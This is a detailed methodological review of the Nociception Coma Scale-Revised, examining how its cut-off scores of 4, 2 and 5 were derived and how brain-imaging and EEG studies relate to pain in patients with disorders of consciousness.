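A patient can score 2 with a single flexion withdrawal, grimace or vocalisation. Some people with complete spinal cord injuries would therefore reach the cut-off by reflex while reporting no pain.

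### Why the cut-off fell

Differences between the stimuli may partly explain the lower 2018 cut-off. The 2012 team measured the pressure with a force gauge, while the 2018 examiners squeezed by hand. If they squeezed less hard, patients would have responded less and a lower cut-off would have worked better. The change in the order of the stimuli probably did not lower the cut-off, because a patient still reacting to a noxious stimulus could score higher on the touch that followed, which would favour a higher cut-off.

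The patients also differed. In the 2018 sample, 41 of the 85 had a type of tracheostomy tube that prevents them from making sounds, and these patients had lower verbal and facial subscores. Unlike the 2012 study, the 2018 study did not exclude people with flaccid paralysis or arm injuries. Both differences would tend to lower the 2018 sample's scores after a noxious stimulus.

A third study makes it unlikely that new stimuli and new patients alone explain the different cut-offs. Lejeune, Thibaut and colleagues (2019), in *Can the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised be used in patients with a tracheostomy?*, again pressed on the nail bed of the middle finger. Of their 125 patients, 64 had also been in the 2012 study. The best cut-off was again 2, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 79.2%. Unlike the other two studies, this one compared nail pressure with rest. This probably matters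 little for the cut-off, since patients in the 2012 study scored about the same at rest as after the taps.

Of the 125 patients, 109 scored at least 2 after nail pressure, and 26 did so during a minute at rest. When Lejeune and colleagues left out the verbal subscore, specificity rose to 92.4% and sensitivity fell to 83.2%. Many of the patients who scored at least 2 at rest had probably made sounds unrelated to the examination, though some may already have been in pain.

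The published results of the 2012 study suggest that 2 might have been the better cut-off there as well. After nail pressure, all 37 minimally conscious patients and at least 26 of the 27 vegetative patients scored 2 or more, so a cut-off of 2 would have missed at most one patient. The 64 scores after the taps totalled only about 33 points. Two of them were 4 or more, accounting for at least 8 points, so at most about 13 of the others could have been 2 or more. A cut-off of 2 would therefore have misclassified at most about 16 of the 128 scores, compared with 19 for a cut-off of 4.

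On these figures, a cut-off of 2 has a higher Youden index than a cut-off of 4. The 2012 paper does not state which rule the researchers used to choose the cut-off, and a rule that gives more weight to specificity could have led them to 4. Some of the apparent change between the studies may therefore come from how the researchers chose the cut-off.

Chance is another possible reason. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when researchers choose a cut-off and estimate its accuracy from the same data. It describes an earlier analysis of another depression questionnaire, which drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people from a pool of more than 13,000. The best cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 across the samples, which overestimated its sensitivity by an average of 7 percentage points.

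The problem is probably less severe for the Nociception Coma Scale, which has fewer possible scores. Half of the results in each study were also positives by design, whereas cases of depression are usually a small minority. But the samples of 64 and 85 were small, and both studies estimated accuracy from the same data they used to choose the cut-off. Applying the cut-off of 4 unchanged to the 2018 patients would have been a fairer test, but the 2018 paper reports no figures for this.

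### What counted as a positive

In both of Chatelle's studies, an occasion counted as positive if the examiner had applied a noxious stimulus. Nobody knew whether the patient was in pain. A patient who withdrew a hand and grimaced by reflex, scoring 4, was a true positive even if they felt nothing. If a patient with a sore shoulder felt pain from the taps and reacted strongly, that counted as a false positive.

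The sensitivity of 73% and specificity of 97% in the 2012 study measure how well the score detects a noxious stimulus. If the 64 patients had behaved in the same way, both figures would have been the same whether none of them could feel pain or all of them were in severe pain whenever the examiner pressed a nail.

This difficulty is an extreme case of a common problem in diagnostic studies. Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025), in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, point out that researchers often cannot determine the target condition with certainty, so their study can only show how well the test agrees with the reference standard. This matters little when the reference standard and the target condition nearly always coincide. In people who can feel pain, hard pressure on a nail bed usually hurts, so the stimulus would be a fair substitute for pain, but it is uncertain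 whether these patients can feel pain.

Even in conscious patients, a stimulus can be a poor guide to pain. In *Validation of the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool-Neuro in brain-injured adults*, 26 of 77 patients denied pain while staff turned them in bed, which the researchers classed as a nociceptive procedure. During a soft touch on the forearm, 44% reported pain, but the touch probably didn't cause it, because 48% had reported pain just before. If the researchers had used the procedure as their reference standard, they would have misclassified many of these patients. Turning someone in bed is often gentler than pressing hard on a fingernail, so the mismatch may be smaller for nail pressure.

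That study used the patients' own reports as the reference standard. During turning, a cut-off of 2 had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 69%. It correctly identified about 39 of the 51 patients who reported pain and excluded about 18 of the 26 who did not. These percentages are lower than those for the Nociception Coma Scale, but they measure how well the cut-off detects felt pain. The two tools have different items and were tested on different patients, so the comparison does not show which is better.

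Chatelle and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that the taps might have hurt some patients. They argued that if many had been hurt, scores would have been as high after the taps as after nail pressure. This argument assumes that scores rise with pain, which the study could not test.

In both studies, patients reacted more strongly to a noxious stimulus than to taps. If they had reacted equally to both, the score would have been of little use for assessing either nociception or pain. But gentle taps are also much weaker than a hard squeeze and less likely to attract attention. Even a sudden loud noise might make a patient startle or grimace. Chatelle and colleagues recommended in 2018 that future studies use a different kind of stimulus at several intensities, partly to allow for how much a stimulus stands out.

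The researchers knew which stimulus the patient had received and recorded the response, whereas a nurse on a ward sees a response and has to infer its cause. How often a positive score is right depends on how common noxious stimuli are. In the studies, they made up half of the occasions. If they made up only 100 of 1,000 observations on a ward, a cut-off of 2, with the accuracy found in 2018, would flag 91 of those 100 and also 108 of the other 900, so fewer than half of the positive scores would follow a noxious stimulus. A cut-off of 4, with the accuracy found in 2012, would flag 73 of the 100 and 27 of the 900, so nearly three-quarters would.

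### From detecting a stimulus to treating pain

In 2012, Chatelle and colleagues suggested that the threshold of 4 might reflect "integrated high-level pain processing". No vegetative patient in their study scored above 4, and earlier brain scans had pointed to fuller processing of noxious stimuli in minimally conscious patients than in vegetative ones. They left confirmation to future imaging studies.

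The suggestion was a reasonable hypothesis, but the researchers inferred it from the patients' diagnoses and did not scan the patients as part of the study. It also concerned scores of 5 or more, whereas the cut-off from the ROC analysis was 4. According to the published figures, about 16 of the 27 vegetative patients scored exactly 4.

Later descriptions of the cut-off blurred this difference. In 2017, Vink and colleagues wrote that the studies gave guidance on choosing a cut-off for "possible pain treatment". In 2018, Chatelle and colleagues called 4 the earlier threshold for the presence of potential pain. The ROC analysis supports neither description, because its reference standard was the type of stimulus.

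Chatelle and colleagues found a cut-off of 2 but advised against using any specific threshold to decide whether a patient needs pain treatment, because the scale can pick up reflex responses, which do not necessarily mean that the patient consciously feels pain. They recommended repeated scoring instead. Lejeune and colleagues also questioned the cut-off of 2, because a reflex withdrawal is enough to reach it. Bonin, Lejeune and Thibaut (2020), in *Nociception Coma Scale Revised allows to identify patients with preserved neural basis*, used a different reference standard, the brain's metabolism at rest, and found a cut-off of 5.

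## The cut-off score of 5 and resting brain metabolism

The cut-offs of 4 and 2 separate a noxious stimulus from a touch or from rest. Bonin and colleagues wanted a cut-off that would identify patients with the brain function needed to feel pain. They reasoned that a patient whose whole cortex is barely working cannot feel pain, so any score such a patient reaches is possible without pain, and only a higher score would be a reason to suspect pain. They judged the state of the cortex from FDG-PET scans, which an earlier study at Liège had compared with scores on the revised scale.

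### What a resting scan measures

In fluorodeoxyglucose positron emission tomography (FDG-PET), the patient receives an injection of slightly altered glucose with a radioactive label. Brain cells take it up like ordinary glucose but cannot break it down completely, so it collects most in the cells that use the most glucose. The scanner maps where the radiation comes from. According to *Mindsight*, a review of diagnostic methods for these patients, this map is a proxy for glucose consumption, which makes it an approximate guide to how much brain tissue still works.

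According to the same review, whole-brain metabolism in the vegetative state is about 40% to 50% of normal and may fall to 30% to 40% over time. Minimally conscious patients tend to have higher metabolism. Bonin's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Pain and nociception assessment and management in patients with severe brain injuries*, cites averages of 42% for vegetative patients and 55% for minimally conscious ones.

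In both Liège studies, the patients were at rest during the scan. An examiner pressed their fingernails on the same day, but not while the scanner was recording. The images therefore show how active the pain network is at rest, not how it responds to a squeezed finger. A region could have near-normal metabolism at rest and still receive no signal from the hand, for instance because the injury has cut the pathway to it.

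### A correlation in the cingulate cortex

In the earlier study, *Nociception Coma Scale-Revised Scores Correlate With Metabolism in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2013), Chatelle, Thibaut and colleagues scanned 49 patients, 21 vegetative and 28 minimally conscious, and looked for brain regions where metabolism rose with the score. They found one, in the posterior part of the anterior cingulate cortex (Z = 2.76, corrected p = 0.018).

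Chatelle and colleagues scaled each patient's regional values to that patient's whole-brain average, so the correlation does not simply mean that patients with healthier brains score higher. They also adjusted for the total score on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, the diagnosis, the cause of the injury and the time since it happened. Metabolism in the cingulate region correlated with scores on the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised but not with scores on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised. The researchers took this as a sign that the Nociception Coma Scale-Revised reflects nociception and pain rather than the level of consciousness.

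The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks from the p-value. A PET image consists of many thousands of small cubes called voxels, and the software tests each one separately. With so many tests, some will look significant by chance, so a search of the whole brain requires strong evidence, typically a Z value between 4 and 5. Small-volume correction lowers this threshold by searching only places the researchers picked beforehand. Chatelle and colleagues picked three spheres with a radius of 10 millimetres, one for the cingulate cortex and one for the insula on each side, centred on points from an earlier study of pain perception. Each sphere is about 4 cubic centimetres, less than 1% of the brain's volume. A Z value of 2.76 is significant within such a sphere but well below the threshold for a whole-brain search.

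It is legitimate to search only the regions that earlier work points to, but there were three spheres, and the Liège researchers analysed them separately in their later study. If they did so here too, a simple correction for the three searches would triple the p-value to about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect was also modest. With 49 patients and this many covariates, a Z value of 2.76 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.4, which would account for about a sixth of the variation. This is probably an overestimate, because it comes from the voxel with the strongest effect in the sphere.

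The correlation also has more than one possible interpretation. Chatelle and colleagues describe this part of the cingulate cortex as a hub that links information about pain to the motor centres that express emotion and carry out goal-directed behaviour. Patients whose cingulate tissue is in better condition may therefore score higher because they can express more, whether or not they feel more pain.

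*Can they Feel?*, an ethics paper on pain and pleasure in covertly conscious patients, cites the correlation to support the view that the scale assesses pain. It describes the correlation as one with "activity" in the anterior cingulate cortex, which a reader could easily take to mean a response to the nail pressure. Chatelle and colleagues did not measure that response, and recommended that future studies scan patients during noxious stimulation.

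### From 209 patients to a cut-off of 5

Bonin and colleagues published their study online in 2019 and in print in 2020. They started with a database of 209 patients at the University Hospital of Liège and narrowed it down in three steps:

1. Fifty patients had a diagnosis of vegetative state after at least five examinations with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised in one week. The best result counted, so one reliable sign of awareness was enough to exclude a patient.
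2. Three experts, who did not know the clinical diagnoses or each other's opinions, judged the scans by eye against one typical vegetative and one typical minimally conscious example. In 26 of the 50 patients, metabolism was low throughout the cortex.
3. Thirteen of these 26 had scores on the revised scale.

For each of the 13, the researchers took the highest score recorded during either the usual nail pressure or a physiotherapy session in which someone stretched the patient's arms and legs. Stretching is not a standardised noxious stimulus, but it may well hurt a patient with stiff, overactive muscles, and the researchers wanted to capture the strongest response each patient could give. According to the individual results in Bonin's thesis, three patients scored 4, five scored 3, three scored 2 and two scored 1. Nobody scored higher than 4, so the researchers set the cut-off at 5.

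The researchers set the cut-off one point above the highest score in the group, without using an ROC curve or weighing missed cases against false alarms. Its validity therefore depends on what one can assume about these 13 people.

### Did the 13 patients feel nothing?

Repeated examinations found no sign of awareness in these patients, and scans showed very low metabolism in the cortex, which suggests that they were unconscious. Bonin and colleagues required a low-metabolism scan to try to exclude patients who seemed vegetative at the bedside but might have covert abilities. Their paper cites an earlier study in which 32% of patients who seemed vegetative at the bedside had scans that suggested such abilities, and 69% of those patients showed signs of consciousness a year later.

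However, the scans can also be wrong. Bonin's thesis gives FDG-PET a sensitivity of 93% for identifying minimally conscious patients, so about one in 14 had a scan that suggested they were unconscious. Researchers calculated that figure for patients whose behaviour had shown some awareness, and they cannot calculate it for patients who are aware but never show it. Those patients could be wrongly included in a group like this one.

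The reasoning also assumes that felt pain depends on the cortex. If it can arise in the brainstem instead, as the dissenting proposal claims, the cut-off of 5 loses its basis. *Mindsight* describes the brainstem as relatively well preserved in vegetative patients.

If some of the 13 did feel pain, the cut-off may be too high. Suppose the three who scored 4 were in pain and the other ten were not. The highest score without pain would then be 3, and the same method would have produced a cut-off of 4.

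### Are 13 patients enough?

The small sample could have pushed the cut-off in the other direction. The highest score in a group can only stay the same or rise as more people join, so a larger group might well have included someone with a 5 or a 6. Even if 20% of all patients with such scans could score 5 or more, a sample of 13 would have about a 5.5% chance (0.8¹³) of including none of them. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 21%, so the data are compatible with as many as one in five such patients reaching the cut-off while feeling nothing. The researchers would have needed 59 such patients, all scoring below 5, to bring that limit below 5%.

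The 2012 study of the revised scale offers some support, since none of its 27 vegetative patients scored above 4 after nail pressure. Taken alone, that result puts an upper limit of about 10.5% on the rate of scores above 4 in such patients. However, the study did not require patients to have a scan showing low metabolism, and its test did not include limb stretching.

It was also harder for the 13 patients to score high than it would be for many others, because 11 of them had a tracheostomy. Lejeune and colleagues compared 28 patients who had a tracheostomy with 37 who did not. Those with a tracheostomy had lower verbal subscores and lower totals, but the motor and facial subscores did not differ significantly. With a working voice, a patient who scored 4 might also have groaned and so reached 5 without any change in the brain.

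Seven of the 13 were taking painkillers, two of them opioids (tramadol and a fentanyl patch). If these drugs dampened reflexes as well as pain, they would have lowered the scores further. Bonin and colleagues list medication among the factors they could not control in a study based on existing records. A fairer maximum would come from patients who can make sounds and have not recently had painkillers, though withholding painkillers for this purpose would be hard to justify.

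### Comparing high scorers with low scorers

Bonin and colleagues then checked whether patients at or above the cut-off had better-preserved brains. They chose 13 patients who had scored 5 or more, to match the first 13 in age, sex and cause of injury, and added 13 healthy people. They called the high scorers "patients with potential pain". Each patient group had eight men and five women, but the causes of injury differed, with traumatic injuries in one low scorer and six high scorers.

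Whole-brain metabolism was highest in the healthy people, lower in the high scorers and lowest in the low scorers. The researchers used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks everyone together and compares the groups' ranks, and reported a value of 33.8. This is the largest value possible for three groups of 13, so every healthy person must have had higher metabolism than every high scorer, and every high scorer higher metabolism than every low scorer.

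The researchers had chosen the low scorers for their low metabolism, and according to the version of the study in Bonin's thesis, the high scorers had to have preserved metabolism on visual inspection. The clear difference in metabolism between the groups was therefore largely a product of the selection, and it cannot independently support the cut-off.

The regional results are more informative, because the researchers again scaled each person's values to that person's whole-brain average. High scorers had higher relative metabolism than low scorers in what the paper calls the left insula (Z = 3.31, corrected p = 0.016), and higher relative metabolism there than even the healthy people. In a brain with low metabolism overall, a region that has lost less than the rest will have a relatively high value after scaling, so this result does not mean that the high scorers' left insula burned more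 glucose than a healthy one.

The published coordinates locate this result only roughly, somewhere near the left insula. The text gives a point 44 millimetres above the reference plane of the standard brain map, while the figure legend gives one 12 millimetres above it and much closer to the side of the head. The two points are about 36 millimetres apart. On the standard map, the first lies above the insula and the second to the side of it. The search sphere was centred 36 millimetres above the plane, so it probably missed most of the insula, and the 2013 study had used the same sphere. Severe injuries also deform the brain, and Bonin and colleagues warn that a region such as the insula may be damaged or displaced in these patients.

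Both patient groups had lower metabolism in the cingulate cortex than healthy people, and Bonin and colleagues reported no difference there between high and low scorers. The 2013 study had found a link with the cingulate cortex and none with the insula, whereas this study found the reverse. Bonin and colleagues concluded that both the left insula and the left anterior cingulate cortex must be preserved for a patient to process pain consciously, although their group comparison does not support this for the cingulate cortex.

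### A result that disappeared

The preprint also reports that the connection between the left insula and the medial frontal gyrus was better preserved in high scorers. Because each patient had only one resting scan, "connection" here means that metabolism in the two regions varied together across patients, and that this pattern differed between the groups.

The reported values for this finding are a Z value of 5.06, a corrected p-value of 0.011 and a peak at coordinates 6, 18 and 36. All five numbers match those for low cingulate metabolism in the low scorers, which came from a different analysis. This looks like a copying error. The legend of the corresponding figure gives a different location.

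The abstract that Bonin and colleagues published in the *Journal of Pain* does not mention the connection, and neither does the thesis version, whose summary is nearly identical. The university's repository entry pairs the published abstract with the preprint, so anyone who downloads the free copy will still find the claim. It is not suitable evidence for the cut-off.

### Score or diagnosis?

Even a reliable difference in metabolism between the two patient groups would be hard to attribute to the score. All 13 low scorers were vegetative, while 10 of the 13 high scorers were minimally conscious. Minimally conscious patients have higher metabolism on average and score higher on the scale, so comparing them with vegetative patients would show a difference in metabolism even if the score had no further connection with the capacity for pain.

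Bonin and colleagues anticipated this objection. They pointed to the other three high scorers, who were vegetative according to their behaviour, and compared each patient's scan with those of 33 healthy people. Metabolism was preserved in the insula on both sides in all three patients, and in the anterior cingulate cortex in two. They suggested that a score of 5 could therefore be a "red flag" for pain processing, and by extension for covert consciousness, in patients who seem unresponsive.

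This is the right kind of evidence because it holds the bedside diagnosis constant, but there is very little of it. The three patients were also in the high-scoring group partly because their scans looked preserved, so finding preserved regions in a closer look at the same scans is unsurprising.

Their individual scores weaken the argument further:

| Patient | At rest | Nail pressure | Stretching |
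|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26, mixed causes | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Woman, 44, lack of oxygen | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Woman, 68, lack of oxygen | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Two of the three scored 4 under nail pressure, the same as the highest of the 13 low scorers. The third scored 5, but she had also scored 5 beforehand, so her score does not show a response to the pressure. She may have been in pain throughout, or moving, grimacing or making sounds for some other reason.

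Bonin and colleagues could have run a better test by comparing patients with the same diagnosis. Of the 50 behaviourally vegetative patients, 24 did not have the uniformly low metabolism that defined the first group. If the cut-off detects a preserved capacity for pain, these 24 should reach 5 more often than the 13 did. The paper gives individual scores for only the three who reached it. Bonin and colleagues could also have compared minimally conscious patients above and below the cut-off, which would again have kept the diagnosis the same.

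### How many patients reach 5

To see what the cut-off would miss, the researchers went through all the minimally conscious patients whom they had assessed with the revised scale since 2011. There were 65. The preprint reports that 15 of them scored 5 or more after nail pressure, a sensitivity of 23%. The revised text in the thesis lowers this to 11 patients, or 17%, and adds figures for lower cut-offs:

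| Cut-off | Reached it after nail pressure | Reached it without a noxious stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 of 65 (74%) | 17 of 65 (26%) |
| 3 | 36 of 65 (55%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| 4 | 23 of 65 (35%) | 1 of 65 (2%) |
| 5 | 11 of 65 (17%) | 1 of 65 (2%) |

Raising the cut-off from 4 to 5 loses 12 of the 23 patients who responded to the nail pressure, without preventing any false alarms. Bonin and colleagues acknowledge that the two cut-offs have the same specificity, but they preferred 5 because some patients with very low metabolism had scored 4. By the Youden index, 2 would again be the best of the four cut-offs and 5 the worst.

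The specificity of 98% means that 64 of 65 minimally conscious patients scored below 5 when nobody was applying a noxious stimulus. The researchers took the cut-off from brain metabolism but, as in the earlier studies, calculated its accuracy by whether a noxious stimulus was applied. The figure therefore does not show how many patients who feel nothing would score below 5 when someone presses their fingernail. The only evidence on that comes from the 13 vegetative patients, and it leaves the upper limit of 21%.

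The sensitivity varies widely between samples. In 2012, about 31 of 37 minimally conscious patients (84%) reached 4 after nail pressure, compared with 35% here, although both samples came largely from the same research group. Bonin and colleagues report that they could not control the intensity of the stimulus, so weaker pressure may explain part of the gap, and tracheostomies may too. A ward that adopts the cut-off of 5 therefore cannot assume that it will detect 17% of noxious stimuli, or any other fixed share.

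In their 2023 review, Bonin and colleagues describe the cut-off of 5 as specific to cortical processing of pain, but also as very conservative, and they advise clinicians not to overlook patients who score lower. The claim that the cut-off is conservative is better founded than the claim that it is specific. In the thesis, Bonin more carefully states that a preserved pain network does not guarantee felt pain, and proposes scanning patients during a standardised noxious stimulus to compare those who score 5 or more with those who score less.

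## What brain responses to noxious stimulation show

A resting scan cannot show whether the signal from a squeezed fingernail reaches the pain network, so researchers have to record brain activity during a noxious stimulus. The first studies to do this are older than the Nociception Coma Scale, and only a few of the later ones used it.

### Three PET studies

Pistoia, Sacco and colleagues (2016), in *Disorders of Consciousness*, summarise three studies that combined PET with strong electrical pulses to the median nerve, which runs down the arm into the hand. The scans tracked blood flow, which rises where neurons become more active.

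Steven Laureys and colleagues published the first study in 2002. In all 15 vegetative patients, the pulses raised blood flow in the midbrain, the thalamus and the primary somatosensory cortex, but not in the secondary somatosensory cortex, the insula or the anterior cingulate cortex. The primary somatosensory cortex also seemed functionally disconnected from association areas in the frontal and parietal lobes. The researchers concluded that these patients had only a limited capacity to process a noxious stimulus.

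In 2003, Kassubek and colleagues found wider activity, including in the posterior insula, in seven patients who had long been vegetative after their brains lost oxygen. In 2008, Boly and colleagues studied five minimally conscious patients. The patients' responses were close to those of 15 healthy people, but covered less of the brain and were more one-sided. The patients' primary somatosensory cortex had also kept its connections with the frontal and parietal areas.

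| Region with a response | Vegetative, 2002 | Vegetative, 2003 | Minimally conscious, 2008 | Healthy, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalamus | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Primary somatosensory cortex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Secondary somatosensory cortex | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cingulate cortex | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prefrontal cortex | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The 2008 study also included 15 vegetative patients, whose brains responded in the same regions as those of the 15 patients in the 2002 study. The two research teams shared several members, so some patients may have been in both studies, and the second result may not independently confirm the first.

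The 2003 scans showed no thalamic response, which is odd because signals from the hand normally pass through the thalamus on their way to the cortex. The scans probably failed to detect the response. If so, the 2002 scans may also have missed weak activity in the insula or the cingulate cortex.

It is also unclear how much of this activity was nociceptive. Bonin and colleagues point out that electrical pulses to the median nerve excite fibres for pressure and vibration as well as Aδ fibres. The isolated response in the primary somatosensory cortex could therefore have come largely from touch.

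According to Pistoia and colleagues, the pulses in the 2008 study produced no behavioural response in either group of patients. The minimally conscious patients would presumably have scored close to 0 on the Nociception Coma Scale, even though their brains responded much like those of healthy people.

### fMRI in 30 vegetative patients

The PET results describe groups, but a clinician needs to know about one patient. In *Brain processing of pain in patients with unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*, Markl, Yu and colleagues (2013) reported individual results for 30 vegetative patients and 15 healthy volunteers. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Each person received three rounds of electrical pulses to the left index finger, with one pulse per second for a minute and then a minute of rest. The volunteers rated the pulses at about 4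 out of 10 for pain.

Markl and colleagues found that 16 of the 30 patients had a significant response in at least one region. Fifteen patients (50%) had activity in the sensory part of the pain network, nine (30%) had activity in the affective part (the anterior cingulate cortex or the anterior insula), and eight had activity in both.

The 50% figure depends on counting the cerebellum as a sensory region. Markl and colleagues acknowledge that the cerebellum is not part of the pain network as usually defined, but include it because it helps process unpleasant stimuli. It was the only "sensory" region that responded in eight of the 15 patients. Without it, the figure falls to seven of 30, or 23%. The affective figure stays at nine of 30, or 30%, but five of those nine patients had no detectable response in the thalamus, the somatosensory cortices or the posterior insula.

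All 15 healthy volunteers reported some pain, but only nine had a response in the affective regions. The six without one included the two who gave the highest pain ratings, 7 and 6 out of 10. Markl and colleagues suspect age is the reason, since those six were on average 18 years older than the others. Whatever the cause, a lack of activity in these regions is weak evidence that a patient feels no pain.

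Markl and colleagues also compared the scans with how patients moved after a noxious stimulus at the bedside. They did not use the Nociception Coma Scale, but the motor subscale of the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised has the same items. In the 26 patients with a motor score, the relationship ran the opposite way from what one might expect:

| Response at the bedside | Any brain response in the scanner |
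|---|---|
| Flexion withdrawal | 3 of 10 |
| Abnormal posturing or no movement | 13 of 16 |

In this sample, patients who withdrew from the stimulus, which would have given them the cut-off score of 2 on the revised scale, were much less likely to have a brain response than those who did not withdraw. Markl and colleagues explain that an injury can damage the motor pathways and spare the sensory ones. This accounts for patients who had a brain response without withdrawing, but not for those who withdrew without a brain response. The latter may have moved in the scanner and spoiled the images, or their spinal reflexes may have been stronger because the cortex had lost control over them. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

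### Nail pressure under infrared light

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of pressure-induced pain in patients with disorders of consciousness*, used almost the same stimulus as the scale. They pressed on the fingernails and toenails of 15 patients, increasing the pressure until the patient responded or the pressure reached 120 newtons per square centimetre. As they pressed, they measured blood oxygen in the outer cortex with near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull but does not reach deep structures such as the thalamus.

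No region showed a significant change in blood oxygen, but the signals from different regions rose and fell together much more closely during the pressure than before it. The correlation reached 0.98 between the motor cortex and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and 0.93 between the motor and primary somatosensory cortices. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such connectivity may be a better sign of pain than activation.

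The correlation may also have risen because of movement or higher blood pressure, either of which can alter the signal under every sensor at once. The examiners pressed until the patient moved, grimaced or made a sound. The researchers filtered and corrected the data, but every light source was about 3 centimetres from its detector, so they had no closely spaced pairs to measure scalp blood flow separately. They assigned eight of the 12 channels over the primary somatosensory cortex to the motor cortex as well. This overlap cannot explain why the correlation rose, but it makes the value of 0.93 hard to interpret.

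Zhang and colleagues pooled vegetative and minimally conscious patients, and some of the diagnoses look doubtful. Two of the seven patients they list as vegetative have a motor subscore of 3 on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which means localisation to noxious stimulation and indicates a minimally conscious state. They watched for the same kinds of behaviour that the Nociception Coma Scale rates but reported no scores on it, and they did not compare the pressure with a touch.

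### Brain waves after a laser pulse

A laser pulse can heat the skin without touching it, which excites nociceptors but not touch fibres. About 200 to 350 milliseconds after a pulse to the hand, electrodes on top of the head record a negative wave (N2) and then a positive one (P2). These waves are usually larger when healthy people find the pulse more painful, so they look like a promising index of pain in people who cannot report it.

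de Tommaso, Navarro and colleagues (2015), in *Cortical responses to salient nociceptive and not nociceptive stimuli*, compared painful laser pulses with tones, a flashed checkerboard and harmless electrical pulses. In 11 healthy people, all four produced similar pairs of waves with a similar distribution over the scalp. A wave of this kind is therefore no proof of pain.

Of the nine patients, five were vegetative, three were minimally conscious and one was emerging from the minimally conscious state. All nine had waves after the laser, though these were often late. Only the emerging patient had waves after all four stimuli, and one vegetative patient responded to the laser alone. De Tommaso and colleagues suggest that a badly injured brain reserves its remaining capacity for stimuli that may signal danger. Alternatively, the laser may have produced more responses because it was the strongest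 of the four stimuli, which the team did not adjust to be equally noticeable.

The size of the waves after tones, images and harmless pulses helped to sort patients by diagnosis, while the size of the waves after laser pulses did not. But when the researchers tested their formula on people they had left out of the calculation, it correctly classified only one of the four minimally conscious patients.

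On the day of the recording, the team also pressed each patient's fingernail and scored the response on the revised scale. The scores correlated with the size of the brain waves that followed tones (r = 0.62, p = 0.035), but not significantly with the size of those that followed laser pulses. De Tommaso and colleagues inferred that the movements the scale records may reflect general recovery more than awareness of pain.

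That is plausible, but nine patients are too few to establish it. A correlation of 0.62 in a sample of nine has a two-sided p-value of about 0.075, so the published value appears to be one-sided. The individual results give a correlation of roughly 0.3 for the laser waves, and the sample is too small to reliably distinguish 0.3 from 0.6. Three of the nine published totals on the revised scale also differ by one point from the sum of their listed items.

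### A larger laser study

In *Cortical Responsiveness to Nociceptive Stimuli in Patients with Chronic Disorders of Consciousness*, Naro, Russo and colleagues (2015) tested 38 patients, 23 of them in a vegetative state, with laser pulses to the face. They wanted to know whether patients without the usual N2 and P2 waves, which depend on Aδ fibres, might still have later waves that depend on C fibres. To excite mainly C fibres, they shone the laser through tiny holes in an aluminium disc, because a smaller patch of skin is less likely to contain Aδ nerve endings, which are sparser.

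Every patient had the earliest wave, which reflects processing that needs no awareness. All 15 minimally conscious patients also had the N2 and P2 waves after ordinary pulses, but 13 of the 23 vegetative patients did not. Six of those 13 had C-fibre waves. Naro and colleagues concluded that clinicians should look for C-fibre waves before deciding that a patient's cortex does not respond. Bonin and colleagues advise caution, because C fibres are very hard to excite selectively without strict temperature control or a patient who can describe the sensation.

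Naro and colleagues found no correlation between the waves and scores on the revised scale. However, they treated absent waves as missing data, so the analysis probably left out the patients with the weakest brain responses. Their table of individual results allows a different comparison among the vegetative patients. (By that table, 14 patients lacked the ordinary N2 and P2 waves, one more than the text reports.)

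| N2 and P2 waves | Vegetative patients | Scored 2 on the revised scale | Average on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ordinary pulses, C-fibre pulses or both | 15 | 10 | 6.0 |
| After neither | 8 | 1 | 3.0 |

None of these patients scored above 2. Those with waves were much more likely to score 2, so the scale seems to track something about the cortical response. But patients with waves also scored twice as high on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which mostly measures responses unrelated to pain. The waves and the Nociception Coma Scale scores may both reflect how well the brain works in general.

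The comparison between diagnoses has the same difficulty. The minimally conscious patients all scored between 5 and 9 on the revised scale, and the vegetative patients between 0 and 2. Dividing the patients at the cut-off of 5 would therefore produce the same two groups as dividing them by diagnosis. The clean split is surprising because few of the minimally conscious patients in Liège reached 5 after nail pressure. The two teams may have stimulated or scored their patients differently.

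### Gamma activity

Naro and Calabrò (2015) argued in *Cortical responses to salient nociceptive and not nociceptive stimuli*, a commentary on de Tommaso's study, that brain waves evoked by laser stimulation do not in themselves indicate conscious pain, and that their absence does not show that a patient cannot feel it. De Tommaso (2016) explains in her reply, *Response*, that they also proposed measuring fast electrical rhythms in the gamma range.

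In 2016, Naro's group applied repeated laser pulses to 33 patients. According to Pistoia and colleagues, gamma activity and scores on the revised scale both rose in all 15 minimally conscious patients but in only five of the 18 vegetative patients. This is the closest agreement between the scale and a brain measure in any of these studies. The diagnosis of those five vegetative patients cannot explain why both measures rose.

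The agreement could still come from muscle activity. Face and scalp muscles produce electrical activity in the gamma range, so a grimace could raise both measures. Checking whether the gamma rise remains in patients who respond only with a limb would help test this. Contrada and colleagues add that gamma activity may reflect arousal or attention instead of conscious pain.

### From an active network to felt pain

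A noxious stimulus that hurts healthy people activates their pain network. In these recordings, the same stimulus activates a patient's pain network, so, the argument goes, the patient probably feels pain too. Markl and colleagues accept that brain activity cannot prove experience, but they think it is risky to deny pain in patients whose anterior insula or cingulate cortex responds.

The strength of this argument depends on how often the network is active without pain. Suppose affective activity appeared in 60% of people in pain, as in Markl's volunteers, and in 30% of people not in pain. Finding it would then double the odds that a patient is in pain, raising a probability of one in five to one in three. If the activity almost never appeared without pain, finding it would be close to conclusive.

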